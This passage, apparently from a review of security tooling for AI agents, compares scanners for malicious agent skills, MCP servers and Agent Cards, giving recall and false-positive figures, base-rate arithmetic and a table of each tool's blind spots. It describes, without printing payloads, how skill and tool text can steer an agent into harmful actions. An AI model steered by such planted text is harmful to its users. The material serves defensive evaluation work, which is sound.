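The classifier had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in its training collections, so it classified harmless skills written in a different style as malicious. A random split hides this weakness because skills from the same collection appear in both the training and test sets. Accuracy measured only on such a split therefore probably overstates how well the classifier would work on a new registry.

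The existing scanners did not solve the problem. On the same three collections, which had 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills, the results were:

| Program | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

Cisco's scanner flagged few harmless skills, but most of its warnings would still be false in a registry where malicious skills are rare. If 100 of a registry's 10,000 skills were malicious, Cisco's scanner would, at the measured rates, flag two or three of them and about 110 harmless skills. The classifier would flag 96 malicious skills and nearly 6,200 harmless ones. About 98% of the alarms would be false in both cases. The registry's operators would have to choose between missing almost every attack and reviewing most of the skills by hand.

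SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones. All 272 of its false alarms came from one collection, where it flagged 60% of the 455 harmless skills. It raised none on the 90 harmless skills from SkillFortifyBench, a test set related to the scanner. Its recall and false-positive rate were both worse when Wang and colleagues excluded SkillFortifyBench. They don't claim that the scanner memorised the examples, but programs often do well on test sets that resemble what their developers had in mind.

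The recall figures also depend heavily on SkillHarm, which supplied 728 of the 839 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. A scanner that missed the type of attack in SkillHarm would have low overall recall.

The test conditions also put the scanners at a disadvantage. They received each skill's main instruction file but not its accompanying scripts, which may contain much of the malicious behaviour. SkillSpector ran without its language model, and Cisco's scanner got credit only for findings of high or critical severity. The results are fair for those settings, but the full programs might do better.

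Scanners produce lists of alerts, but a test requires a yes or no, so researchers always have to choose how to turn one into the other. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), researchers used one set of skills to choose the minimum number of alerts that counted as a yes for each scanner, then kept these thresholds fixed for the final test on another set. The threshold was one alert for the default version of Cisco's skill scanner, six for OSS-Detect-Backdoor, which looks for backdoors in open-source software, and 11 for a set of YARA rules.

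On average, OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised 11.7 alerts on a harmless skill and 6.3 on a malicious one. A user who reviewed the skills with the most alerts first would therefore tend to start with harmless ones. Perhaps the harmless skills contained more code for the scanner's rules to match.

### The tools side by side

No study has tested all the main tools on the same material, so their accuracy figures can't be used to rank them. Some figures are the share of planted attacks that a tool caught, and others are the share of its reports that a person confirmed. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. AI-Infra-Guard caught 63 of the 110 malicious servers in the eleven classes tabulated above, but Zha and colleagues confirmed only 37% of its reports on ordinary servers.

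It also matters who ran the test. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms in its developers' test but several in the ToFu team's. The figures for VIPER-MCP, ToFu, SCAN-MCP and SecCard come from the teams that built them, as do those for the patterns in Kraishan's registry census.

| Tool | What it reads | Does it run the target? | Question it addresses | Best measured accuracy | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
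| Snyk Agent Scan | Text from MCP servers, and skills | Starts local servers | Does the text contain suspicious instructions? | Caught 4 of 120 malicious servers (2025 version) | Harmful code behind a harmless description |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, text checks | Text from MCP servers | Starts local servers, or reads a saved tool list | Does the text resemble known threats? | 15.9% recall, 16.3% false-positive rate (YARA rules only) | Flaws and attacks in the code |
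| Cisco MCP Scanner, behavioural mode | Source code and descriptions | No | Does the code match the description? | 0 of 2 reports correct, on honest servers | Vague descriptions, and ordinary programming mistakes |
| AI-Infra-Guard, code audit | Source code and settings | No | Does the code contain an attack or a flaw? | Caught 63 of 110 malicious servers; 37% precision on ordinary ones | Misleading text |
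| VIPER-MCP | Source code, then the server's behaviour | Yes, through an agent | Can text steer an agent into triggering a flaw? | 92% recall, 0% false-positive rate | Flaws outside its three types, and tool chains |
| ToFu | Tool descriptions and behaviour | Yes, calls the tools directly | Does a tool accept input it should refuse? | About 80% of reports correct | Servers that need a login or won't start |
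| SCAN-MCP | Source code | No, but a person runs the tests it writes | Can one tool, or several together, cause harm? | 83% of reports confirmed | Chains that cross from one server to another |
| Kraishan's patterns | Public source code | No | How common are weaknesses in the registry? | Precision from 17% to 93%, depending on the weakness | Servers without public code |
| Petrel | Public records, then the server's handshake | Connects but calls no tools | Which MCP servers are online? | Not measured | Servers with neutral names or a login |
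| Corvus | Replies from live servers | Yes | Does a deployed server show signs of a flaw? | Not measured | Flaws that leave no trace in a reply |
| Cisco A2A Scanner | Agent Cards, endpoints and any available code | Contacts the endpoint but sends no task | Does the card or endpoint show warning signs? | Not measured | What the agent does with a task |
| SecCard | Text of Agent Cards | No | Is the card trying to manipulate a model? | 89% recall, 5% false-positive rate on public cards, with GPT-5.5 | False claims that sound plausible |
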